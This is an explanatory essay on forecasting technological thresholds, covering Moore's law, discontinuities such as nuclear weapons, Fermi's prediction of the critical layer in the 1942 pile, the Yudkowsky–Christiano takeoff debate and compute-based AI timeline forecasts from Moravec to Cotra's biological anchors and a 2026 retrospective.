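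Moore's law has continued past more predicted limits than most trends have. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip-maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Many engineers later expected progress to stop at features of about one micrometre, because manufacturers print circuits with light and the light they then used had a wavelength of nearly half a micrometre. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, corrected the patterns for blurring and put water between the lens and the chip. They eventually printed features several times smaller than the wavelength of the light.

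A second warning concerned the layer of silicon dioxide that insulates the switch in each transistor. By the early 2000s it was about five atoms thick, and electrons leaked through it. Quantum mechanics did limit how thin a silicon dioxide layer could be, but in 2007 Intel began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator, which could be thicker and still do the same job.

Moore's law was easier to defend because its doubling time was lengthened. Sullivan (1996) points out in *PREDICTION* that the original doubling time was twelve months, while people in the 1990s quoted eighteen. Moore himself had changed it to two years in 1975. Over a decade, doubling every year gives a factor of 1,024, while doubling every two years gives 32. Progress continued despite predictions that it would stop, but more slowly than the original trend.

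Claims about physical limits and claims about unsolved difficulties may both come with equations, so it helps to ask what the limit applies to. A physical limit follows from a law that people have tested well outside the technology in question, and it covers every possible design of a certain kind. For example, no heat engine running between a hot source at temperature T₁ and a cold sink at T₂ can have an efficiency above 1 − T₂/T₁, and no vehicle can travel faster than light. An unsolved difficulty belongs to a particular material or design, such as silicon dioxide or a propeller of a certain size, and disappears when someone changes that material or design.

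The limit on steam power was a mix of the two. The temperature formula was a law of physics, but the 565°C in it came from the properties of steel. Gas turbines burn fuel at well over 1,000°C, and their exhaust is still hot enough to boil water for a steam turbine. The best combined plants now convert more than 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity. *Comparative Study on Energy R&D Performance* credits this advance to decades of earlier research, much of it for markets outside energy, so a utility engineer who looked only at steam plants could easily have missed it.

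A physical limit is most useful to a forecaster when it is close. The number of doublings left is log₂(limit/current value).

| Quantity | Level | Physical or logical limit | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the best steam plants, 1960s | 40% | 64% | 0.7 |
| Share of US energy used to make electricity, 2000 | 33% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Speed of a crewed vehicle, 1969 | 24,800 mph | 671 million mph | 14.7 |
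| Yield of the largest bomb, 1961 | 50 megatons | none known | no limit |

Anyone who had worked out the first figure in 1965 could have predicted that the trend in steam-plant efficiency would end within one more doubling. The same calculation would not have predicted the end of the trends in speed and yield, which stopped far short of any physical limit because the next step cost too much or was no longer worth taking.

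An engineering limit can also last a long time even if no law of physics imposes it. The clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take each second, rose more than a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, to nearly 4 billion. Chips then became too hot to run much faster, and stronger cooling cost more than most buyers would pay. Twenty-two years later, the fastest desktop processors run at about 6 billion steps per second.

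## Nuclear fission: a jump the trend missed and a threshold that was predicted

Vehicle speed, turbine size and bomb size all ended up below their trend lines, but a quantity can also jump far above its line. In 1945 the energy people could get from a kilogram of explosive rose by an amount that would have taken thousands of years on the old trend. The first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in December 1942, also crossed a sharp threshold, but its builders had predicted almost exactly how large it would be when it did. Both events bear on Adams's fourth premise, that the danger arrives suddenly.

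### Energy per kilogram

Engineers rate explosives by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT that has the same explosive power as one kilogram of the explosive. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), this rose from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500.

A rise from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The table extends that trend beyond 1945.

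| | Relative effectiveness | Year in which the old trend gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Best chemical explosives before 1945 | about 2 | 1945 |
| First nuclear weapons, by weight of the whole bomb | about 4,500 | about 7500 |
| Fission of every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 | about 20 million | about 13,600 |

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend give more than 3,000 years. These figures slightly understate the jump because they are based on the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive material in conventional weapons.

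Chemical explosives could not have closed the gap. They release energy by rearranging the electrons that hold their atoms together. A molecule of TNT gives off about 10 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single atoms), while a uranium nucleus gives off about 200 million electronvolts when it splits. The molecule and the uranium atom weigh nearly the same, so fission releases about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram.

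Physicists could have estimated this energy without data on explosives. Einstein's formula E = mc² implies that a nucleus loses mass when it releases energy. In the 1920s Francis Aston, a chemist and physicist at Cambridge, measured atomic masses to about one part in 10,000. He found that medium-sized atoms have less mass per particle than heavy ones, so a heavy nucleus would lose mass if it broke into two medium-sized ones. For uranium the loss is about nine parts in 10,000. Aston had not yet measured uranium, but his curve of mass per particle rose towards the heaviest elements.

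The masses showed how much energy was there, but not how to release it. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the nucleus, believed it might hold great stores of energy but dismissed the idea of controlled production as "moonshine". Aston was more worried, and warned in his 1922 Nobel lecture that an experiment might set off all the hydrogen on Earth at once. His masses gave the right scale of energy, but the runaway reaction he feared is impossible.

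In *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, Anderson credits the physicist Leo Szilard with inventing the chain reaction eight years before Enrico Fermi built one, though Szilard did not yet know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938, and physicists soon found that a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons. Together, these facts implied that a chain reaction was possible, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Someone who followed nuclear physics therefore had about six and a half years' warning, which the trend in explosives did not provide, before the first bomb test in July 1945.

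### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, investigated whether such jumps are common. Its main report, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), covers 38 trends in 21 areas. The researchers collected possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each example, they chose something to measure, such as the speed of an Atlantic crossing, and looked for historical data.

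AI Impacts measured discontinuities in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has made 100 years' progress in five years, which is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years. Grace called it robust if she judged that it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

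Ten events passed both tests.

| Event | Quantity that jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 |
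| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest temperature at which it works | 140 |

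These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. But AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound on the rate in similar trends. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found 12 with big discontinuities. Its author guessed that about a third of these would survive closer study, which would leave four in 50, or 8%. A commenter who described how AI Impacts had filtered its cases thought even 8% might be too high. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because one counts trends and the other counts technologies, but the true rate for an arbitrary technology is probably closer to 8%.

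The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. However, Grace noticed that the size of British warships had grown more like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The ship lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

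Choosing a different quantity can make a jump disappear. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, an early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it replaced, or $111,000 including development. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton, though the comparison favours TNT because its price leaves out the rest of the bomb. A chart of explosive power per dollar therefore shows no clear progress in 1945.

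Deaths per raid did not jump either. In March 1945 about 280 American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, mostly by fire. In August a single bomber killed a comparable number in Hiroshima. The damage one bomber could do had jumped, and a planner who tracked only cost or deaths per raid would have missed it.

Some jumps could be predicted by watching the right trend. Early aeroplanes got steadily faster, but they could not beat ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, the record for the fastest crossing jumped from the speed of ships to that of planes, which had been improving since 1903. Missiles are an even clearer case. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic at all it must travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone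 who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have forecast the jump.

### The multiplication factor

AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosives to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not directly to the chain reaction. The chain reaction is abrupt in a different way, and a reactor is the clearest example.

A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, and the split releases two or three more neutrons. Some of them escape the reactor, other nuclei absorb some without splitting, and the rest cause more fissions. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions each fission causes.

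If k is less than 1, each generation of fissions is smaller than the last, and a chain that starts with one fission dies out. The average total number of fissions in the chain is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

| k | Total fissions from one starting fission |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | no limit |

Uranium provides its own starting fissions, because a few of its nuclei split spontaneously all the time. At k = 0.999, a reactor settles at a steady output 1,000 times the rate of spontaneous fission. Raising k by only 0.2%, to 1.001, makes the output keep growing. Each generation is then 0.1% larger than the one before, so the reaction is about 2.7 times as strong after 1,000 generations and 22,000 times as strong after 10,000.

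The output gives some warning before the threshold, rising tenfold as k goes from 0.9 to 0.99 and tenfold again by 0.999. The formula is von Foerster's hyperbola with k in place of time and 1 in place of the doomsday date, so its reciprocal, 1 − k, falls in a straight line to zero at the threshold.

### Predicting the critical layer

In the autumn of 1942, Fermi's group built a pile of graphite bricks and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago, adding layers about four inches thick. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so every layer raised k. The group needed to know in advance which layer would bring k to 1.

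*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), which the American government had kept secret until 1951, describes the method. Every night the group left indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity, A. Eventually A would rise sharply towards infinity. This is hard to observe, as Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, so the group plotted a quantity that would fall to zero.

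Dividing R², where R is the pile's effective radius, by A removes the growth that comes simply from a bigger pile. If k would only just reach 1 in an infinitely large pile, A grows in proportion to R², and R²/A stays constant. With better materials, A grows faster than R², so R²/A falls, reaching zero when the actual pile reaches k = 1.

The first three columns below come from Fermi's readings. The last shows where a straight line through each reading and the previous one would reach zero. (The reading before the first row was 390, at layer 15.)

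| Layers built | A, counts per minute | R²/A | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 78 | 320 | 37 |
| 23 | 119 | 294 | 68 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 51 |
| 33 | 345 | 178 | 47 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 51 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 | 51 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 55 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi drew a curve through all the points and found that it reached zero at about the 56th layer. The group stopped at the 57th, where k was about 1.0006 with all the neutron absorbers removed.

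A semi-log plot of A would have been much less useful. Activity rose 2.8-fold between layers 51 and 54, and extending that exponential gives about 35,000 counts per minute at layer 57. Nothing on the plot would have marked layer 56 as special.

The group also relied on earlier tests of their materials in smaller piles, from which they calculated that k would be between 1.03 and 1.07 in an infinitely large pile, depending on the arrangement. They therefore knew beforehand that a pile of finite size could work, but they could predict the exact size less accurately. Smyth reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The group had deliberately made the design generous, and the measured values of k were also slightly too low, by 0.003 or 0.004 according to Fermi.

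Long before the critical layer, the builders put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. Any one strip was enough to keep k below 1, and the builders removed the strips once a day to check progress. On 2 December they withdrew the last strip in stages. Fermi was confident enough of the outcome to stop for lunch before they finished. According to TIME, he announced shortly before 4 p.m., "The curve is exponential."

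### Why the reaction grew slowly

The pile reached only about half a watt that day, and its output took about a minute to double. With k just above 1, output grows only slightly in each generation, but most generations in a graphite pile last only about a thousandth of a second. If fission had released every neutron immediately, the output would have doubled in a little over a second.

The difference comes from delayed neutrons. About 0.65% of the neutrons appear when fragments of split nuclei decay, an average of about 13 seconds after the fission. This delay is long enough to raise the average generation time to nearly a tenth of a second. As long as k is only slightly above 1, the reaction cannot keep growing without the delayed neutrons, so their delay limits how fast it grows.

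This gave the operators plenty of time. If k stayed the same throughout, the pile's power would take 21 minutes at its actual rate to grow from half a watt to a megawatt, which is 21 doublings, compared with about 25 seconds without the delayed neutrons. Fermi found that with one control strip a centimetre past the critical position, the pile took hours to respond. He could hold the output steady by occasionally moving the strip a centimetre or two by hand.

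The protection fails once k exceeds about 1.0065, because the prompt neutrons (those released immediately) can then sustain the reaction without the late ones. In January 1961, someone pulled the central control rod of SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, much too far out by hand. The reactor's output rose from almost nothing to about 20 gigawatts within a few thousandths of a second, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three operators.

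A threshold in k can produce either a gradual or a sudden change over time, depending on how far k goes past the threshold and how long each generation takes. The formula 1/(1 − k) includes neither quantity.

### Moving only part of the way

Operators who load fuel into a new reactor still use a version of Fermi's graph. They plot the reciprocal of the neutron count against the amount of fuel and extend the line to zero.

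The line can be badly wrong when the reactor is far from critical. If a detector sits too close to the neutron source, most of the neutrons it counts come straight from the source. The count barely changes as operators add fuel, so the line stays nearly flat and reaches zero much too late. Near the critical point, neutrons from fission far outnumber the rest and the line suddenly turns downward. Operators therefore use several detectors and rely on the one that predicts the earliest threshold. They also advance only part of the predicted distance, commonly half, before measuring again.

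Fermi's readings show why the halfway rule works. At layer 23, the line through the last two points predicted that the pile would go critical at layer 68, but the true figure was 56. A crew that built to layer 67 without checking would have gone far past the critical size. Under the halfway rule, they would have stopped at layer 45, eleven short, and used a new reading to correct the forecast.

### Neutrons and people

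Von Foerster's population curve rises to infinity in the same way as the activity in the pile, and plotting the reciprocal of either gives a line that falls to zero. The forecast for the pile was right to within about a layer, but the population left von Foerster's curve decades before the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

The biggest difference is in the mechanism. At low power, a neutron's chance of causing a fission doesn't depend on how many other neutrons there are. The physics that Fermi measured at layer 25 therefore still applied at layer 56, when the foil's activity was much higher. People change their behaviour as their circumstances change, and the population left its curve because richer families chose to have fewer children. (A reactor at high power can leave its curve for a similar reason, because heat changes k.)

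Fermi's group also took readings close to the threshold, the last of them two layers short of it, at 96% of the critical height. The population forecasters in 1960 had only a few estimates from the decades that best determined the date they predicted, and they could not hold the population steady while they checked the curve.

The graph predicted the layer of bricks at which the threshold would be reached. The date depended on how fast people stacked the bricks, and they could stop at any time. Using a threshold like this to predict when a danger will arrive therefore also requires a forecast of how quickly people will approach it.

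### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In September 2021, two AI researchers discussed the pile while arguing about how suddenly AI might transform the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected an abrupt change, with little effect on the economy beforehand. Paul Christiano expected growth to speed up visibly over several years, and had predicted in a 2018 essay that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. But he gave a fast change about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

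Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about AI that improves AI. Christiano argued that someone will build a system that is mediocre at this before anyone builds one that is great at it, so people will see the effects grow. Yudkowsky disagreed, because in a feedback process, multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to hugely different results. He agreed that a nearly critical pile existed about an hour before the first critical one, but said it did almost nothing useful. He argued that a predecessor can have 95% of the technology and still have much less than 10% of the effect.

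His other examples included the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which had no forerunner that flew slightly more slowly, and the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees have brains broadly similar to ours but none of our technology.

Christiano answered that quantities people are working hard to improve usually change gradually, because somebody has already found the easy gains. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for building technology, so a fairly small change in their brains could greatly increase that ability as a side effect. Companies, by contrast, are trying to make AI useful. He also argued that new inventions tend to start out poor, as the Wrights' aeroplane did, and by the time they matter an industry is improving them in small steps.

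He accepted that the atomic bomb was an extreme case but thought it less abrupt than the change Yudkowsky expected from AI. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, took years and tens of billions of today's dollars. He thought a significant improvement in destruction per dollar would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more. AI Impacts' cost estimates fit this view. Yudkowsky objected that, with hindsight, someone can always find a graph on which the bomb looks ordinary.

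AI Impacts' other results partly support Christiano. Grace separated features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from the other quantities in the study. Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, counting the less certain ones, and the other quantities averaged 0.7. Jumps were also more common in features than in measures closer to the main purpose of an activity, roughly as one would expect if hard work on a goal makes progress smoother. But the researchers did not choose their sample at random, and a tendency does not rule out exceptions. Nuclear weapons were an exception, since they brought thousands of years' worth of progress at once even though armies had wanted more powerful explosives for centuries.

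The two men also argued about AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat a leading Go player in 2016. By Christiano's figures, Go programs had been improving by about one stone (the game's unit of handicap) a year. He first put AlphaGo's successor about five years ahead of that trend, then revised this to about ten, which is roughly AI Impacts' minimum for a discontinuity. He attributed the jump to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. That fits his rule about neglected problems, but it also means a trend can jump when someone with much more money joins in.

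Yudkowsky's reactor example shows that a small, smooth change in an input can completely change what happens next. It doesn't show whether AI development has a number like k, or how close to 1 that number is. It is also a poor example of a threshold without warning, because the foil's activity had risen almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54. The IAEA notes that when the pile started up, the Army had already acquired land at Oak Ridge and was negotiating contracts for full-size reactors. Producing a bomb still took another two and a half years of industrial work.

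Christiano's examples show that smooth progress is common, particularly in large industries, but not that it is safe, and his own forecast was fast. As an illustration, he suggested that AI might make AI research twice as fast, double its speed again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a year. This is hyperbolic growth again, so both men expected an extremely fast final stage. They disagreed about how much people would see before it.

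A measurement that served the same purpose as R²/A would help settle that. Christiano proposed picking a task that AI can already do and measuring how quickly the computing power it needs falls over time. Yudkowsky said this would be interesting to know, but he doubted it would measure anything important.

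## Dating machine intelligence from the growth of computing power

Since the 1980s, forecasters have predicted the year machine intelligence will arrive by estimating how much computing the human brain does and extending the growth of computing power until it reaches that amount. They use the brain because it is the only working example of general intelligence. These forecasts depend heavily on Adams's third premise, that somebody knows which level of the quantity matters. Fermi's group knew before building the pile that it would behave differently once k passed 1, because that threshold follows from the meaning of k, but nobody has a comparable number for machine intelligence.

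### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early forecast of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). He started with the retina because scientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. He estimated how many computer operations per second would do the same job, then scaled this up to the whole brain and got 10 trillion (10¹³). Finally, he extended the trend in computing power to estimate when machines would reach that speed.

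Yudkowsky retells this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay of invented conversations with forecasters. In it, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec's prediction in the book is more guarded. He calculated that, if the trend held, $10 million supercomputers would reach this speed before 2010 and $1,000 home computers would follow by 2030. He expected machines to surpass people within about fifty years.

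The hardware arrived early. Yudkowsky dates its arrival to 2008, but on the usual supercomputer benchmark, Japan's Earth Simulator passed 35 trillion operations per second in 2002, and Virginia Tech built a machine capable of 10 trillion for about $5 million in 2003. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do as much. Computing power kept growing as predicted, but the predicted threshold for human-level intelligence was wrong, since none of these machines was anywhere near as intelligent as a person.

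Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec has a good defence. If a threshold is wrong by a factor F, the date is wrong by log₂F doubling times. With computing power doubling every year, a thousandfold error shifts the date by only ten years, so "2010" becomes "2000 to 2020". The main attraction of a steep line is that even a poor guess at the threshold gives a usable date. But the fastest supercomputers now do more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, a hundred thousand times Moravec's figure, and the whole range of dates has passed.

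In 2001, according to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. Even the hardware fell short, since graphics cards at about that price in 2023 performed about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second at ordinary precision and perhaps ten times as many at very low precision. Kurzweil was therefore too optimistic by a factor of 50 to 500.

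Kurzweil also expected computing to keep improving on the same curve for decades after machines matched people. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the curve wouldn't bend upward, since machines that think thousands of times faster than people would presumably design better chips faster. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep the trend going. He could be right, but only if the extra research almost perfectly offset the growing difficulty of further improvement, and neither the graph nor his answer gives a reason to expect that.

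### Cotra's six reference points

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when "transformative AI", AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive. Moravec had estimated the operations needed to run a mind, but a modern AI model first has to be trained on data, which takes vastly more computation than running it for a second. Cotra therefore looked for a threshold in training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model.

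Scott Alexander explains Cotra's calculation in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second. If each firing counts as roughly one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain, so she raised the figure to 10¹⁶. At ten operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), a model performing that many operations would have 10¹⁵ parameters. Scaling laws fitted to earlier AI models then implied that training it would take at least 10³⁰ operations.

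How much more computation is needed depends on the "horizon", the time it takes to find out whether an action worked. Someone playing a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone starting a company may wait ten years. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, each needing a thousand times as much computation as the one before. She also used three reference points that don't depend on the size of the brain in the same way.

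| Reference point | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized model, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| The human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime figure is the brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second multiplied by the billion seconds it takes to mature, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives as the first 32 years. The genome figure treats human DNA as a model with 750 million parameters and a long horizon. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and 10⁵ operations per second per animal, on the assumption that all animals are nematode worms and the rest are a rounding error. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six figures are too low. (These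 are Alexander's rounded values, and some of Cotra's own medians are higher.)

She then estimated when somebody could afford such a run. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. She assumed that this price would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed over every two to three years, and that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that. With a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms too, these assumptions give the following figures for the 10³³ threshold.

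| | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10³³ | 6 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Operations per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Cost of the run | $10 quadrillion | $39 trillion | $150 billion |
| Spending on the largest run | a few million dollars | $5.7 billion | $180 billion |

The cost falls below the spending in about 2040. Cotra's overall forecast was later, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. It was later partly because a third of the weight lies above 10³³, and partly because she limited how far algorithms could improve and capped spending at 1% of national income.

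On these assumptions, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by about 2.6 years. Her lowest and highest reference points differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which moves the date by more than forty years.

Alexander tested the model by changing several settings at once, including the weights, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The shift was small partly because he had made hardware prices fall more slowly and algorithms improve faster, and these changes partly offset each other. Varying one input at a time would have shown more clearly how much the median depends on each.

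He also found it odd that four of the six methods, despite being so different, gave dates within twenty years of 2050. To show how little a date can mean, he imagined a Victorian scientist predicting when people will travel through space. The scientist reasons that because the Moon travels through space, a spaceship must be as big as the Moon. Ships doubled in length about every 18 years up to the *Great Eastern*, and the scientist, who gets the Moon's size wrong by a factor of ten, calculates that it is 10.8 doublings away. The scientist therefore predicts that spaceships will arrive in 2052.

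### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objects to the whole method, first because it leaves out inputs. He argues that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building intelligence, and how much computing power they would need given that knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. Knowledge grows, so the computing power needed must be falling and will at some point meet the rising supply, but one graph isn't enough to predict when.

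He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, people would know only that the problem was getting worse. They could not calculate the date of the disaster, because nobody knows the current minimum.

He next argues that an engineer cannot infer from the brain's computing power how much a different design needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI should have arrived when computers could draw that much power, because everybody knows that brains and chips use energy differently. They also use computation differently, he argues, and comparing them by computation seems more sensible only because people understand computation less well. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to work in parallel, while a chip can carry out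 billions of steps one after another.

Cotra had included a term for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought a steady halving of the computation required could not represent a change of method. He reckoned that her rate implied the techniques of 2006, before the rise of deep learning (training large many-layered networks), could match any AI of 2021 if they had about fifty times as much computing power. He thought this was plainly false because in 2006 there was no standard way to get better results from more computation.

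Finally, Yudkowsky argued that somebody looking back from 2040 will be able to find a trend that AI followed exactly, but that forecasters today can't tell which trend it will be. He noted that Cotra's median also fitted the writer Charles Platt's half-serious rule that forecasts always put AI thirty years away.

Yudkowsky also thought that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median. This seems to conflict with his claim that her number is uninformative, because then it can't also be a predictable overestimate. He lets his imaginary opponents raise this objection, admits that they have a point, and separates the two claims. Moravec had predicted AI too early, so past failures didn't support the argument that the next forecast would be too late. Yudkowsky's argument for an earlier date was that researchers look for methods that need less computing power, and that thirty years is long enough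 to find one.

### What the method can still do

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim Cotra never made. He argued that her calculation describes one expensive way to build transformative AI. By the time somebody can afford it, in his view, they will use it or have found something cheaper, so the date is a soft upper bound and new methods can only make it earlier.

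This works if the expensive way would succeed at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that scaling up the design of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop helping at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design would probably work, given decades of further innovation. Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky's view. But developers also changed how they train and run models, so nobody has tested the exact design Yudkowsky meant.

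Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, defended the attention to hardware. In an exchange that Alexander quotes, he pointed out that computing power had grown by many factors of ten while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and a forecaster should model most carefully an input that changes far more than the others. He also used the figures as bounds. Evolution's total rules out most of the very high estimates, and a forecaster shouldn't expect much from a computer with less power than an insect's brain. Between those bounds, the chance of success in a given year should be highest when computing power is growing fastest and fall if growth stalls.

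Paul Christiano used chess to compare progress in hardware and software. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computation. With modern hardware, it could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost, which suggests that hardware mattered far more. But he added that the old algorithms could not reach the standard of 2015 with any practical amount of computation, so software mattered far more for reaching that standard. Forecasters of AI also want to know what it takes to reach a level no machine has reached, so the example supports Yudkowsky at least as much as Shulman.

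Karnofsky and Shulman both thought that Moravec's forecast had done well. Karnofsky called it "impressively good" for a prediction made decades ahead about a technology with no roadmap. Most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was too far off to think about, and Moravec's date of 2010 to 2020 was closer to the truth. Shulman wrote that AI was years behind the forecast but that the boom had come at roughly the right level of computing power.

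This praise is partly circular, though, because Karnofsky was comparing Moravec's forecast with other forecasts, his own of about 2060 and Yudkowsky's earlier one, rather than with an outcome. Useful AI arrived when computers were a few factors of ten past Moravec's level. That supports using the brain's computing power as a rough guide to the right few decades, but a forecaster who had prepared for 2010 would still have been badly wrong.

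Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's objections persuasive, the one against biological comparisons and the one about changes of method. He thought they mostly made the date more uncertain, without showing which way to move it.

### The 2026 retrospective

In February 2026 Alexander revisited Cotra's report in his own *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then most forecasters expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and her median looked about twenty years too late. He used John Crox's comparison of actual growth up to 2025 with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who revised her model in 2023. "Effective compute" is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both quadruples it. Each number below is the factor by which a quantity grows in a year.

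| | Cotra and Davidson | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the largest training runs | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 is implied by the other two numbers in its column. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, and their remaining shortfall arose partly because they ignored that training runs were getting longer.

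Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the best such program of 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because she expected progress to be harder on a broad, poorly defined task. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy gains. With a 16-month halving time, the model would have had effective compute growing about 4.7 times a year, still less than half the actual rate.

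When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model predicted human-level AI in 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one input was bad. That may be right, but the 2030 date is also a forecast, so it can't yet confirm the method. Many people in the field now expect a similar date, but they are looking at the same trends, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

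He also concludes that the change of method Yudkowsky predicted has not come, since the scaling laws have mostly held. The clearest departure from them came in about 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, but he thinks it was too small to matter much here. Yudkowsky had also written, however, that even a modest advance within deep learning would invalidate the calculation if it made costs halve in less than two years. Costs fell by a factor of three every year, so Yudkowsky had correctly identified where the forecast would fail, although no new paradigm caused the failure.

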